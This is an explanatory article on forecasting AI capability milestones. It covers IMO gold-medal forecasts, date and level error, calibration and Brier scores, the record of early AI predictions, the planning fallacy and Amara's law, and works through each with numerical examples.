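# Forecasting AI capability milestones, and how forecasts err over short and long horizons

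## Milestones, forecast horizons and the measurement of error

Forecasting AI capability milestones means naming particular things that artificial intelligence may become able to do and assigning dates or probabilities to them. A milestone is a capability or event defined well enough for people to agree later on whether and when it occurred. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns. Officials and investors consult these forecasts because they have to plan for AI systems that do not exist yet.

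A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a well-documented example. The IMO is a yearly six-problem contest for pre-university students, about 8% of whom win gold. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including experts in the subjects of the questions and superforecasters, who had top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They were asked in what year an AI system would win gold. In July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that a Google DeepMind system had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

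### Why forecasters set milestones

Most people who forecast when milestones like this one will be reached are interested in a more distant one, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND define AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, where forecasters can build a track record.

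Milestones also help people judge whether progress is ahead of or behind their forecast. Suppose someone expects AGI in 2040 and, on the way there, an IMO gold medal in 2030. When the medal comes in 2025, she has to either move her AGI date earlier or explain why the medal has less to do with AGI than she thought. People can easily pick the comfortable answer after the fact, so it helps to write down beforehand how the forecast would change.

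In 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI alignment researchers who had long argued about how smoothly AI would progress, gave different probabilities that an AI system would be able to win gold at one of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put his own probability at under 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as over 16%. He then worked out the stakes using exactly 8% and 16%. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two men equally should multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. A gold would shift the odds towards Yudkowsky by a factor of 16/8, or one bit. No gold would shift them towards Christiano by a factor of 92/84, about 1.1, or roughly an eighth of a bit. Christiano conceded in the comments that readers could reasonably update less than this,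 since neither man had studied the question very carefully.

It is unclear how well accuracy on near-term milestones predicts accuracy on distant ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may predict well whether a model will pass 90% on a given test by next year but predict AGI badly. In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions and their views on long-run risks. Near-term accuracy could still prove a useful guide, since the distant questions remain open, but the accurate forecasters shared no view of the far future that others could adopt.

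### What makes a milestone usable

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) take their requirements for forecasting targets from the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe. A target should be well defined, possible to judge objectively, and reasonably probable in the near term, and it should give decision makers some useful indication of progress. They add that such targets are very difficult to write in practice.

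An IMO gold medal looks easy to judge, but the same performance could satisfy one forecast's wording and leave another unresolved. IMO coordinators graded DeepMind's answers by the criteria they use for students but, as Luong and Lockhart note, did not validate the system or the process behind the answers. Christiano's terms required a system that existed before the contest and worked under its time controls. After a gold-level result in July 2025, one commenter on his post thought that it did not yet meet the standard of the bet, and another thought that it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, required a large language model (LLM) open to the public, and DeepMind planned to give its model to trusted testers first.

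A clear result on a milestone can also have little to do with the capability that the milestone is meant to track. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* who had served on the jury of a harder contest went through the 2015 Olympiad and concluded that a program with dedicated solvers for geometry and certain equations might score 35 points there without coming close to solving the hardest problem. A gold medal won that way would have been weak evidence about general reasoning. Christiano gave a separate, lower probability, under 4%, for solving the hardest problem.

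How the 2025 model won mattered a good deal. DeepMind's 2024 systems had reached the silver-medal standard, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 model worked from the official problem text and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's four and a half hours. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published shortly before the 2025 contest, separates results that might generate hype from results that would show something new, and begins by noting how high the baseline already was.

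Gaming can also distort benchmark scores. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops measuring well once people optimise for it, and Sarma and colleagues collect cases from AI. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, researchers found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that test questions had leaked into its training data. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Scores also become less informative as they approach the top of the scale. GPT-3 got about 43% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 got 86.4% in 2023, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, where differences of a few points mean little.

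### The main kinds of milestone

The closer a milestone is to the end point, the harder it tends to be to judge whether it has been reached. A benchmark score, such as 90% on MMLU, is easy to verify because anyone with the test can check it. Human-level performance on a task, such as winning an IMO gold medal, is a standard that outsiders understand, though a system may reach it with a narrow method. A newer kind of milestone uses task length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's task time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This scale does not stop at 100%, but somebody has to keep building longer tasks.

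Economic measures are closer to what most people mean by transformation. Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet at 25% on four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. They would have had to agree on an accounting scheme that felt right to both, and to exclude growth from causes such as recovery from a pandemic. Yudkowsky also expected AI to end the world first, so he could hardly win before 2045 except just before the catastrophe.

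A milestone can also be defined by AI replacing a job. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI system that the leading AI company would keep using to write code even if the alternative were to keep its human programmers instead. This milestone bears directly on how fast AI companies can build their next systems. But no company is likely to face exactly that choice, and outsiders will have to infer the date from indirect signs.

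### Date error and level error

Forecasts of progress can be wrong about dates or about levels. Date error is how much earlier or later a milestone arrived than forecast. Level error is how far a measured quantity was above or below its forecast on a fixed date. For example, the best score on a hypothetical benchmark is 40% in January 2024, and a forecaster expects it to rise by 10 points a year, but it rises by 15. In January 2026 the score reaches 70%, which is 10 points above the forecast for that date and one year earlier than the forecast date for that score.

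| | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in January 2026 | 60% | 70% | Level: 10 points above forecast |
| Date of reaching 80% | January 2028 | September 2026 | Date: 16 months earlier than forecast |

In the top row, "forecasters underestimated progress" means that the forecast level was too low, and in the bottom row it means that the forecast date was too late. For quantities that should fall, such as costs, a level above the forecast means that progress was slower than expected. In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50.

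A forecast can look accurate on scores and poor on dates, because the date error equals the level error divided by the actual speed of progress. On the invented benchmark, an error of 10 points, with scores rising by 15 points a year, meant that 60% was passed eight months early. Near the top of a test, where scores may rise by only 2 points a year, an error of 4 points corresponds to two years.

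### Median, mode and interval

A date forecast spreads probability over many years, but people usually quote only one number from it. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode is the most likely year. For example, a forecaster might give 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028 and 15% to 2029, and spread the other 40% thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median falls in 2029, because the probabilities add up to 45% by the end of 2028 and 60% by the end of 2029. It is common for the median to be later than the mode, because a milestone can arrive decades after the most likely year but no earlier than the date of the forecast.

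The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, led to confusion between a forecast's median and its mode, the single most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the intelligence explosion (a runaway speed-up in which AI improves AI) from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing, but that 2027 remained his mode. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median, which made the forecast seem to have moved later by more than it had. The AI Futures Project corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

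An interval shows how unsure the forecaster is. In early 2025, the combined forecast of 15 people on the Metaculus question had a median of 21 November 2025. It put a quarter of the probability before 21 June 2025 and a quarter after 25 August 2026, so the middle half covered fourteen months, five before the median and nine after. It also put 7.1% of the probability on dates after the start of 2030.

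### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 10% probability, about one in ten occurs. The experts' 8.6% forecast for the IMO medal is therefore not enough to show that they were poorly calibrated; that would require many of their forecasts near 8%. Even a large set of forecasts can mislead, because the outcomes of AI questions are correlated. A single unexpected advance in training methods may lift a dozen benchmarks above their forecasts in the same year, and those dozen misses are not much stronger evidence of poor calibration than one miss.

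The Brier score measures accuracy question by question. Take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are three invented questions:

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes 90% on a test | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
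| An AI system wins a programming contest | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| An AI system wins a mathematics medal | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

The mean is 0.94 divided by 3, or about 0.31. This forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three questions but, because of one confident miss, still did worse than someone who said 50% throughout. The choice of scoring rule also affects how far apart two forecasters seem. On the real IMO question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, which looks like a small difference. It looks large when measured in bits, as Christiano does, because 8.6% is nearly four times 2.3%, a difference of 1.9 bits. A Brier score also has no sign, so it cannot show whether someone expected too much progress or too little.

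### Inside view, outside view and conditions

Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case, as Christiano did when he looked up IMO problems and medal thresholds. Solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold, some problems are nearly mechanical, and AI developers would get four tries, so he wrote that his probability "had to go way up".

Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, called the reference class. Extending a trend line is a similar method. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They could do this without knowing how the programs would improve. The outside view is also the usual remedy for the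 planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner than similar past projects did. Its weakness is that it provides no rule for choosing the class, and the choice affects the forecast. A forecaster who groups the IMO medal with "tests that AI developers passed quickly" will give an earlier date than one who groups it with "things AI researchers promised too soon".

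Many forecasts hold only under a condition, for instance that nobody deliberately slows AI development down. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, because a bare 20% does not help an official who needs to know whether a policy would change it. Readers have to keep the two sorts apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone 60% by 2030 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown 25% likely. Her unconditional figure is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Someone who quotes 60% and someone who quotes 47.5% may agree about everything. If the slowdown happens, the 60% lapses and nobody can score it, which is a convenient exit for a forecaster who was going to be wrong. The condition needs as clear a test as the milestone. (Does a licensing law count as a deliberate slowdown? Does an export ban on chips?)

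### What the record has to settle

Past forecasts can be used to test whether the direction of error depends on the forecast horizon, on what people forecast, or on who does the forecasting. According to Amara's law, the horizon matters most, because we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Results from the 2022 tournament suggest that the horizon is not a complete explanation. Over similar horizons of two to three years, participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups erred in the same direction on each subject, though by different amounts.

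Comparisons between forecast horizons can also be biased by which forecasts have resolved. If a milestone forecast for 2050 arrives earlier, the forecast date was too late, but nobody can show that the date was too early until 2050 has passed. Every long-range forecast that has resolved before its date was therefore too late. A simple count of resolved milestones would seem to confirm the long-run half of Amara's law even if forecasters erred equally often in both directions. Level errors avoid this bias because the score can be checked on the fixed date, whether the forecast was too high or too low.

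## Early predictions of AI that ran late, and the planning fallacy

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. The talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), was joint work with Allen Newell, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

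| Prediction for November 1967 | When it came true | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 1997 | 30 years |
| Important new theorem | Arguably 1996 | 29 years or more |
| Music that critics value | No agreed date | Unclear |
| Most psychological theories as programs | Not met | |

Only the chess prediction has a clear date of fulfilment. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after a forecast that had allowed ten. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years, but people had posed the problem, and mathematicians can disagree about how important it was. The strongest candidates for a computer's own theorem date from the 2020s. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music in 1957, and Simon reported that a competent judge found the result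 aesthetically interesting. The music prediction can't be dated because there is no clear point at which computer music went from "interesting" to having "considerable aesthetic value".

Simon had little to extrapolate from, and he warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were still very few. One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and his own group's program found proofs of mathematical theorems. Another played a fair game of checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. From these he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

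### How optimistic the early researchers were

Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found two reasons in the histories for the early confidence. Some researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have understood the core of human intelligence. Some also expected to find out within a few years how people think. On either view the remaining work looked short. (Deep Blue later played chess better than anyone and could do nothing else.)

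Simon's best-known forecast was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology, gives the target year as 1985, which fits the usual dating of the forecast to 1965. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980, but machines could not do all human work by either year.

It is less clear what Simon was predicting, because he wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that he meant high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone used in later surveys, at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People can keep a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, since they then work where the machines'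 lead is smallest. But HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper at every task, and they are not if it still pays to hire people for some jobs. Simon's forecast was wrong, though somewhat less extravagant than it sounds when quoted alone.

The mathematician I. J. Good revised his dates in public, so his forecasts can be compared over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, provided that it came within a century. That puts it in 1979, with a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines that design better machines would drive an explosive advance in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His targets differ a little in wording, but between 1962 and 1970 the wait he predicted grew from 16 years to 24.

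Other famous predictions deserve less weight. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The reporter, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and said the robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Muehlhauser concludes that people commonly exaggerate the hype of the period, although he finds that hype about human-level AI did peak between 1956 and 1973.

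Not everyone was optimistic. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed. At the same event, John McCarthy and Minsky tried to talk John Pierce of Bell Labs out of his doubts, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. A 1972 survey is better evidence of general opinion than these exchanges. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992, but the rest had not made the overly early predictions that people remember from the period.

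Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The US defence research agency had reduced its AI funding, a critical report had led the British government to end support at all but two universities, and many researchers had learned from their own failed predictions. Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, but mostly for expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's decisions in one narrow task. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. At a panel in 1984, while money was still coming in, senior researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" to warn colleagues against overpromising again.

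The field's reputation for premature predictions of human-level AI rests largely on statements a handful of people made over about fifteen years, which matters for anyone using the record to correct today's forecasts. Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories and checked many quotations at their source, but he calls his search non-systematic. He guesses that with under 15 hours of study in the 1960s he might have believed Simon and Minsky, and that after 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He made that guess knowing who had turned out to be right.

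### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range, and he and Sotala then counted how far ahead each date lay. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by non-experts. *AI timeline predictions*, a forum post about these results, observes that 15 to 25 years fits them better than the familiar joke that AI is always 20 to 30 years away.

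One explanation is that such a date suits the predictor, because it is near enough to make his work seem relevant and too far off for anyone to hold him to it during his career. Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and that both sets resembled those of 15 predictions that had already failed. They inferred that expertise added nothing and that recent predictions probably shared the old errors.

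Later work has cast doubt on both inferences. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. It did have a column for whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument, and exactly 62 predictions carried that label. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictors by occupation, 54% of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. So there is a cluster, but its size varies by group and is much smaller among AI researchers outside the AGI community, though the groups are small.

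AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a deeper fault in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that AI has not arrived by the end of 2010. All three batches of ten-year predictions have then failed, along with two of the twenty-year batches and one of the thirty-year batches. Ten-year predictions make up a third of all predictions but half of the failed ones, so failed predictions should have shorter horizons on average than predictions in general. If the two sets look alike, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then later predictors must have chosen shorter horizons than earlier ones, and the similarity is not evidence that the two generations reasoned in the same way.

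Forecasters can keep predicting AI in 20 years without acting in bad faith. Suppose AI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening in any year, regardless of what happened before. The median wait is 20 years. After a decade without the discovery, the median wait is still 20 years, so a forecaster who repeats the same number is perfectly calibrated. Repeating it would count against him if he had learned a great deal in that decade. AI Impacts likewise says that constant forecasts are some evidence that people ignore what happens around them, but weaker evidence than they seem.

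Early predictions were, however, more optimistic. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the collection with duplicates and survey summaries removed, leaving 65 predictions. The median prediction was 30 years ahead. All six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than that. If each had an even chance of being shorter, the chance of all six being shorter would be 1.6%. But predictions from before and after 2000 had similar forecast horizons.

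The same data contradict another explanation, that people predict a technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates fell at about the predictors' seventieth birthdays. Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 predictors of human-level AI, and only 12 of them, or 22%, had chosen a date within five years of their expected death. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted number of years until AI. If the law held, the correlation would be strongly negative, because older people have less time left. Maes may have been right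 about her colleagues, who were predicting a different technology with a more personal appeal, but these results don't support the law as a reason to distrust AI forecasts in general.

All of these collections overrepresent people with something exciting to announce. Muehlhauser attributes 46 of the 65 predictions to three small groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of 1990s futurists, and the subjects of one interview series. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey medians were about a decade later. Readers who adjust a modern survey's forecasts to offset the optimism of public statements may therefore be correcting for a bias the survey doesn't have.

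### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed an explanation for late projects that does not assume vanity or dishonesty. Psychologists usually cite its 1979 publication, but it had already appeared in *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US defence research agency. Kahneman and Tversky call the information used in the inside view singular and the information used in the outside view distributional. People rely mostly on singular information, even when they have little of it. This leads to the planning fallacy when they predict how long their own work will take, because they go through the steps of the plan and neglect how long such plans have taken before.

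Estimating a completion date by going through a plan's steps produces a date that is too early, because the plan finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong. If a building project needs ten things to go right, including deliveries, weather and labour relations, and each has a 95% chance, the chance that all ten go right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of at least one delay, even though each delay is unlikely. Kahneman and Tversky cite research suggesting that people do not intuitively grasp how quickly small risks add up.

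They thought that adding slack, the obvious remedy, rarely works, because the original date acts as an anchor and the planner doesn't move far enough from it. They recommended asking how long similar projects usually take, without trying to imagine how this particular one might fail.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter proposed a law that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. His example was computer chess. People used to predict, as Simon and Newell did, that a computer would be world champion in ten years, and ten years later the day still seemed more than ten years away. A computer did win in 1997, 18 years after the book. The law agrees with what Kahneman and Tversky say about anchors, but it is useless for setting dates because it implies that any allowance for delay is too small.

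### How late projects run

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured the bias in work that mattered to the people doing it. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit the thesis, then a date "if everything went as well as it possibly could" and another if everything went as poorly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

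| | Best estimate | Everything goes well | Everything goes poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days, on average | 33.9 | 27.4 | 48.6 |
| Actual days, on average | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Students who finished in time | 29.7% | 10.8% | 48.7% |
| Average size of the miss, in days | 22.6 | 28.2 | 23.2 |

The students took an average of 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date. The average excludes four students who had not submitted two semesters later, so the true figure was higher.

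Two other results from the study complicate the advice to add time. The predictions correlated at 0.77 with the actual times, so students who named later dates tended to finish later, and the estimates were informative despite their bias. The pessimistic dates also cut the average lateness from 21.6 days to 6.9, but they were no more accurate than the best estimates, with a typical error still about 23 days. Adding time to every date makes some predictions too late instead of too early, which lowers the average lateness without reducing the typical error.

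In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. The participants talked mostly about their plans for the task and little about past tasks. They blamed earlier delays on temporary, outside causes, so they saw no reason to expect another. The optimistic bias disappeared when the experimenters told people to connect their past experience with their prediction. People who predicted when someone else would finish made the opposite error and named dates that were too late.

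For projects larger than a one-person thesis, the standard figures come from the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues, and they are mostly about cost. In 2002 he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%. In 2011 Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported on 1,471 information technology projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but for one project in six, the overruns averaged 200% on cost and almost 70% on schedule.

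The one sixth of projects that overran by an average of 200% contribute about 33 percentage points to the overall average, more than the full 27. If both averages weight every project equally, the other five sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. The typical IT project in this sample therefore roughly kept to its budget, and a minority with very large overruns produced the average overrun. A forecaster who adds 27% to every plan will overestimate the cost of most projects and greatly underestimate the cost of the rest.

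Unlike the students, promoters of large projects also have a motive to give low estimates, because they need approval and an honest estimate may not win it. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues suspected deliberate understatement in the transport data, and Buehler and colleagues mention the possibility too. An outside observer can't tell from a late opening alone whether the planners lied or fell for the planning fallacy.

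### Correcting a two-year software plan

Kahneman and Tversky propose a five-step procedure that combines the reference class with what the planner knows about the project. The example below applies it to an invented software project planned to take 24 months.

1. *Choose the class.* Absolute durations are hard to compare across different products, so the manager uses the ratio of actual to planned time. Her class is the firm's last ten projects of similar size.
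2. *Find the distribution.* The ten ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.5. Three projects met their plan. The mean is 1.5, which for this plan means 36 months, and the median is 1.25, or 30 months.
3. *Make an intuitive estimate.* She likes this team and has added some slack. Her own guess is a ratio of 1.1, about 26 months.
4. *Assess predictability.* She asks herself how often, given two past projects at the planning stage, she could have said which would overrun more. She thinks 65% of the time. Twice that share minus one gives 0.3, a rough stand-in for the correlation between her guesses and the outcomes.
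5. *Move the estimate towards the class.* The corrected ratio is 1.5 + 0.3 × (1.1 − 1.5), or 1.38, which comes to 33 months.

The formula would keep her estimate of 26 months if she could rank every pair of projects correctly, and would replace it with the class mean of 36 if she did no better than chance. Most people are surprised by how little weight the details of the case should get. The details narrow the uncertainty even less. Under standard assumptions, the range for one project is the range for the class times the square root of one minus the squared correlation, so with a correlation of 0.3 it is still 95% as wide as the class range.

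The 33-month estimate is a mean, and one project that took 3.5 times its planned time pulls it upwards, so the team will more likely than not finish sooner. Someone signing a contract with penalties should care about the long tail. Suppose that 36 months have passed and the software is unfinished. Only the projects with ratios of 1.6, 2.0 and 3.5 remain comparable, and their mean is 2.37, or 57 months. The team is already a year late and can now expect to need another 21 months. Ten cases are far too few to trust that number, but when the tail is long, a project that is already late is likely to run later still.

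Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that they had not tested the procedure systematically. The manager also has to choose the reference class herself. She might have had only two cases if she had used projects by the same team, while using all software ever planned would have given her thousands of cases but taught her little about her firm.

### Whether to add time to AI forecasts

An AI company that announces a capability for a certain year has made a plan, but a forecaster who predicts that some AI system, built by anyone, will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in a certain year isn't working from anyone's list of steps. Kahneman and Tversky gave the discovery of a cure for leukaemia as an example of an event whose date is hard to estimate from distributional information, meaning data on how long similar cases took, because little exists. Predicting a first-ever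 AI capability is much closer to that than to predicting when a student will finish a thesis.

Competition also matters, because a milestone can arrive on schedule even if most teams run late. Suppose that five teams each plan to reach a milestone by the end of 2027, and that each has a 30% chance of being on time, about the same as the Waterloo students. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is on time is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Competition helps less when teams use similar methods and chips, as AI teams do. If all five are stuck on the same unsolved problem, they will probably all be late, and the chance stays near 30%.

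Rising budgets shorten the delay caused by underestimating the work. If a milestone needs 100 units of effort and the field spends 10 units a year, it takes ten years, or twenty if the job turns out to be twice as large. If spending instead starts at 10 units a year and grows by 50% annually, the 100 units take about four and a half years and the 200 units about six, so the same mistake adds only about a year and a half. A forecaster who assumed constant spending would have predicted ten years, which is too pessimistic even though she underestimated the job by half. But spending can also fall, as AI funding did in the 1970s, and if a forecast already assumes growth, that growth won't bring the milestone any earlier than predicted.

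Money helps most when the way forward is known. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from insight. They argue that people predict grind fairly well, and that even video games, which take a lot of creative work, seldom miss their release dates by a huge margin. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. Many old AI forecasts assumed that intelligent machines would follow once computers matched the brain's processing power. These forecasts treated AI as a matter of grind, so they are only as strong as the argument that processing power was the only thing missing.

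Early AI predictions give some reason to add time to forecasts for the whole field, especially for a forecaster who thinks current systems still lack some basic idea. Chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed, and every researcher of the 1960s who promised human-level machines within twenty years was wrong. But these were a few outspoken people at a time when AI research was tiny, and recent revisions have mostly gone the other way. Sarma and colleagues find that over the past five years surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved their dates for AGI earlier. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Daniel Kokotajlo's median at about 2070 in 2018, as far as one can infer it from a forecast he made then, and at 2030 by November 2020. These earlier dates may still be wrong, and nobody knows yet whether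 2030 was too early, but people whose dates keep moving closer are not behaving like planners who keep asking for extensions. Multiplying their forecast waiting times by 1.6 because theses run late would confuse two different errors. Amara's law, which says that people underestimate technology in the long run, would even be a reason to shorten the distant forecasts.

The argument for adding time to a forecast is much stronger when a company predicts when it will reach its own target. The people who set the date know the plan in detail, which makes the outcomes of other projects seem irrelevant. They also set the date together, and *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports research by Buehler and colleagues in which groups made even more optimistic estimates than individuals. An early date may also please investors and recruits. Finally, the target depends on one team, so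 a competitor's success can't make the prediction come true.

There are reasons not to discount the company's date too heavily. The company may have chosen it after seeing results that outsiders have not, just as the students knew something real about their theses. Deadlines also help get work finished. In another of Buehler and colleagues' surveys, students said they finished 73% of their projects on the day they were due. A company with a public deadline will try hard to have something to show, though it may be tempted to show something easier than it promised. The onlookers in the last Waterloo experiment were too pessimistic about other people's work, and people who doubt a rival's schedule may be too. The company's own earlier targets are the natural reference class, provided that someone recorded what each one required when it was announced.

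## Amara's law and forecasts of technology over short and long horizons

The planning fallacy and Amara's law are both reasons to push near-term forecasts later. But Amara's law is also a reason to move long-term forecasts earlier, so it conflicts with adding time to every date because projects run late.

### Versions of the maxim

The maxim is named after the American futurist Roy Amara, but J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computing pioneer, printed a version earlier, in his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future*. Licklider called it a "modern maxim", so he was repeating something he had heard. Amara, president of the Institute for the Future in California, gave his version in 1978, and Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* prints the two together. Many people know the idea from Bill Gates, whose wording WIST (2023), a quotation collection, cites from the afterword to the 1996 edition of *The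 Road Ahead*.

| Version | People expect too much of | People expect too little of | What they misjudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1965 | One year | Five or ten years | What can be done |
| Amara, 1978 | The short run | The long run | The effect of a technology |
| Gates, 1996 | The next two years | Ten years | What will happen |

In Licklider's version, forecasts switch from overestimating progress to underestimating it somewhere between one and five years out, and in Gates's, between two and ten. Amara gave no numbers, so people can defend his version against almost any outcome by choosing when the long run begins.

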